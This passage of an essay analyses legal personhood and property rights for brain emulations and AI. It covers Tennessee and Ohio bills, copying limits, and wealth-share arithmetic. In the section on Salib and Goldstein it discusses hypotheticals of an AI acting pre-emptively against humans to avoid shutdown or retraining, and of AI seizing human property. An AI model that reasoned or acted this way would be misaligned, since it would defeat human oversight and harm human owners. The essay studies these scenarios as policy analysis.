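The lawyer would have a much weaker case in Tennessee, because an emulation is plainly a software program. The original version of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) was even stricter and defined a "natural person" as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, but legislators later dropped that definition. This leaves a small gap, because existing law gives some rights to "natural persons" and "human beings" as well as to "persons", according to Legilist's *SB 837*.

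Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the broadest bill. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, which fairly describes an emulation. Under the bill, AI could not marry, manage a company or own property, and its earnings would go to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state would probably finish the year without any substantial AI rules.

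Suppose the accountant who wanted to become competitive uploaded after the Ohio bill became law. If the scan destroyed her brain, she would presumably be legally dead, and her house would go to her heirs. The emulation couldn't inherit it. Its wages would belong to whoever ran the chips, and nothing in the bill would stop that person from deleting it.

Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, worry about people who are only partly machine. The ban's definition of AI might cover an implant that restores an Alzheimer's patient's memory, and they ask whether the patient could still marry. The drafters surely didn't intend that problem, but it gets harder in a case Chalmers imagined, where circuits replace one percent of a man's brain each month. At some point in those hundred months, he would legally stop being a person and become somebody's property,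 although no replacement had changed his thinking. The ban's sponsor has argued that a donkey that could speak still wouldn't be human. That is true, but the man, unlike the donkey, started out human.

Current law gives emulations no advantage over designed AI, because it treats both as property, or at least as things that can't own property. This protects biological humans, who would own whatever AI earned, but anyone who uploaded would lose that protection. Income that stays with biological humans doesn't count towards the human-derived share unless they spend it on running emulations or become emulations themselves.

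The first emulation is probably decades away, so legislators have time to change these laws. But the Regulatory Review notes that none of the laws or bills expires or requires a scientific review. It suggests making them expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or reviewing them whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Public opinion may also shift, and the specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey expected about a third of citizens to support civil rights for digital minds within ten years of the first one's creation. Support for emulations might be higher, because some voters would have known them as people.

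### Owning things through somebody else

An emulation without legal personhood could still benefit from property that someone else holds. The accountant could put her savings into a company before the scan and choose human directors who promise to pay for her chips. Many American states let people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, and a trust for an emulation might work similarly.

The accountant couldn't sue directors who broke their promise, so she would need a human ally who could. AI-run companies raise a related problem. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. If a company can be a legal person while an AI makes all its decisions, denying personhood to the AI itself achieves little.

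Copies would complicate this further. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* describes the "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal structure proposed by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib to make AI agents identifiable and accountable. They think that when an AI agent causes harm, the hardest question will be which AI did it. A bank would have the same trouble telling apart a thousand copies of one uploaded accountant, since they would all have the same name, signature and childhood memories.

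### Votes and limits on copying

If a legislature did recognize emulations, elections would soon become a problem. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) considers how rules made for humans would work for minds that can copy themselves. One person, one vote is a reasonable rule when a new voter takes eighteen years to produce, but not when a candidate can rent chips for an afternoon and create ten thousand voters.

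One remedy is to divide the original's vote among its copies. This removes the reason to make copies just before an election, but if there were ten thousand copies, one that had lived separately for ten years would have its own interests and still only a ten-thousandth of a vote. Another remedy is to limit copying, for example by requiring anyone who makes a copy to give it enough to live on. A state that guaranteed every citizen an income would almost certainly need such a rule, because at Binder's prices each extra emulation would cost the state $350 million a year.

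A copying limit that applied only to emulations would reduce the human-derived share, because AI companies could go on copying designed AI. To protect that share, the limit would have to cover designed AI too, or come with some other limit on how much designed AI runs. If a law reserved 2% of the world's chips for human-derived minds, their share of computing could not fall below 2%, however much better their competitors became.

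Reserving chips for emulations protects the human-derived share more directly than any other arrangement, but the temptation to break the rule would keep growing. If the economy became a thousand times bigger and the reserved chips kept their share of its value, they would be worth twenty times as much as all the chips in the world today. AI could also do far more work on them than emulations could. Inspectors would have to protect the chips from nearly every company in the world, which would be almost as hard as enforcing a complete ban on designed AI.

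### Giving AI property as well

Salib and Goldstein argue for nearly the opposite policy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). If an AI has aims of its own but no legal rights, people can switch it off or retrain it at any time, so it has a reason to act against them first. People know this, so they have a reason to switch it off before it acts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

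Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then profit from repeated trade, and either side would lose those profits by attacking the other. A promise not to switch an AI off wouldn't help much, because the AI would have no reason to believe it.

To see how far this goes, suppose an AI could either seize property worth V once or go on earning g a year from trade. If trade has a probability δ of continuing each year, the AI does better by trading when

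g ÷ (1 − δ) > V

If an AI earns $1 billion a year from trading with people, and the trade has a 95% chance of continuing each year, trading is worth $20 billion to it, so it should not seize property worth less than that. In the long run, though, people would have less to sell while their investments kept growing, so the AI would gain less from trade and more from seizure. Its incentive to keep trading would therefore weaken as human-derived minds came to need that protection more.

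A second reason for AI systems to respect human property is that they would need property law to deal with each other, and a court that let one of them take a human's shares might next let them take each other's. This reason might last longer because it would hold even if people had nothing useful to sell, as long as AI owners thought that exceptions would spread. It is probably the best argument for giving AI property rights.

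One country may not be able to decide alone whether AI can own property. The historian Yuval Harari has called for a global ban on AI personhood, but *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* reports that he also predicts AI agents will probably be legal persons in at least some countries within five years. A company that wanted its AI to own things could then move to one of those countries.

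### Living on investments

Hanson expects biological humans to live mostly on investments once emulations do the work. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few useful skills, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property, and the locals probably will if they rely on the same laws in dealing with each other. If designed AI did the work instead, emulations would also depend on having their property respected.

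Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls Hanson's picture too optimistic. It predicts that very intelligent uploads would find a way to take all biological humans' income, and that the humans would then die out unless the uploads gave them welfare. The article doesn't explain how the uploads would do this, which is a serious gap because someone who owns a small piece of every company and never trades is hard to outwit.

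But such an owner still depends on managers, and very fast managers would experience centuries between annual meetings, in which they could find a loophole, issue new shares to each other or persuade a government to tax idle capital. Hanson's retirees also have protections that emulations might lack. They can vote, and younger people have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire one day, whereas AI systems would not expect to become human.

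### How a small loss halves a share

Nobody would have to steal anything for the owners' share to shrink. Suppose their wealth doubles k times for each doubling of the economy, with k slightly below one because they spend some of their returns or pay tax on them. After n doublings,

share = starting share × 2^(−(1 − k) × n)

At k = 0.95, the share halves in twenty doublings.

| Wealth doublings per economic doubling | Economic doublings until the share halves | Time, doubling monthly | Time, doubling every 15 years |
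|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 8 years | 1,500 years |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 months | 300 years |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 months | 150 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 months | 30 years |

The owners in the second row lose about 3.4% of their wealth per doubling. At today's growth rate, that is about 0.23% a year, less than many investment funds charge in fees.

They would still have about half a million times their original wealth after twenty doublings, but they would lose influence because somebody else would own most of everything.

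Ordinary living costs would reduce a person's share of a fast-growing economy only slightly. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in an economy that doubles every month, earns the same return as everyone else, and spends $3,000 at the end of each month. Her spending reduces her share by about 3% in total, however long she continues, because her wealth soon dwarfs her bills. The dangerous losses are those that grow with wealth, such as taxes, management fees, new shares issued to managers, and increasingly expensive tastes.

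The losses would also add up for less time than the formula implies. If growth stopped after about 44 doublings, when the economy might be using all of the Sun's output, owners with k at 0.95 would still have 22% of their original share. After that, they would keep this remaining share only if they spent no more than they earned.

The same arithmetic can compare Salib and Goldstein's policy with a ban on AI property. Suppose humans and human-derived minds start with everything. Under a ban, they keep everything until the ban fails, and then lose it all. If the ban has a 5% chance of failing per doubling, they have a 36% chance of still owning everything after twenty doublings. If AI can own property and the wealth of humans and human-derived minds grows at k = 0.95, they own half of everything by then. The two policies give the same expected share if the ban's chance of failing is 3.4% per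 doubling. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who cares only about the human-derived share might still want AI to own property.

### What horses lacked

People who expect AI to take every job often mention horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Once engines took over the work, owners had no reason to keep feeding the animals.

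Horses had no property to support them when motor vehicles took over their work. Humans own almost everything, so they could lose every job and still collect the income from the machines that replaced them. This is a strong reason to doubt that people would share the horses' fate, but it applies only to those who own something. A person with no savings would depend on relatives, charity or the state. An emulation that a company made for a job, and that the law treated as equipment, would be in almost exactly the same position as the horses.

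People can also lose their property while the legal system stays intact. Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million by 1934. Much of the loss came through an act of Congress that divided tribal land into private plots and opened the rest to settlers. The settlers relied on property law among themselves, and taking tribal land didn't make their own property noticeably less secure. This weakens the argument that AI owners would protect human property in order to protect theirs. They might find it easy to make an exception for humans, as long as it was clear that the exception applied to no one else.

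### Whether anyone could enforce the rules for long

All these protections would have to hold for dozens of doublings. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make this possible. Institutions today drift because officials die or change their minds, and successors read the old rules differently. An institution run by AI could store its aims as digital files, keep copies in many places and compare them regularly. If it was unsure how to apply a rule, it could consult a saved version of the mind that wrote the rule.

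Copying is very effective against random damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, and the copies fail independently, a majority of nine copies will go wrong only about once in 80 million checks. But a clever hacker, or an argument that persuades one copy, might well compromise all nine.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps far longer, assuming its builders can align AI and it is powerful enough to defeat any challenger. It would most easily become that strong if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

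Hanson's reading of history is much less encouraging. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, he finds that two ways to influence the distant future, saving money for later use and building global institutions that preserve what we value, have had rather little effect so far. For billions of years, most influence on the distant future came from creatures making more like themselves, and for many thousands of years, cultures have passed on their practices in a similar way. Individual organizations have been short-lived, and global governance has "mostly been nonexistent".

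This evidence is of little use for predicting how long an AI-run institution would last, since no past institution could copy its officials or restore them from a backup. It is more relevant to whether one would be created. The great powers would have to agree on what to protect and hand over the means to protect it, and they have never done anything close to that.

If they did agree, they would also have to define "person" in a way that includes emulations. An institution that enforced Tennessee's definition for a million years would prevent emulations from owning anything during that time.
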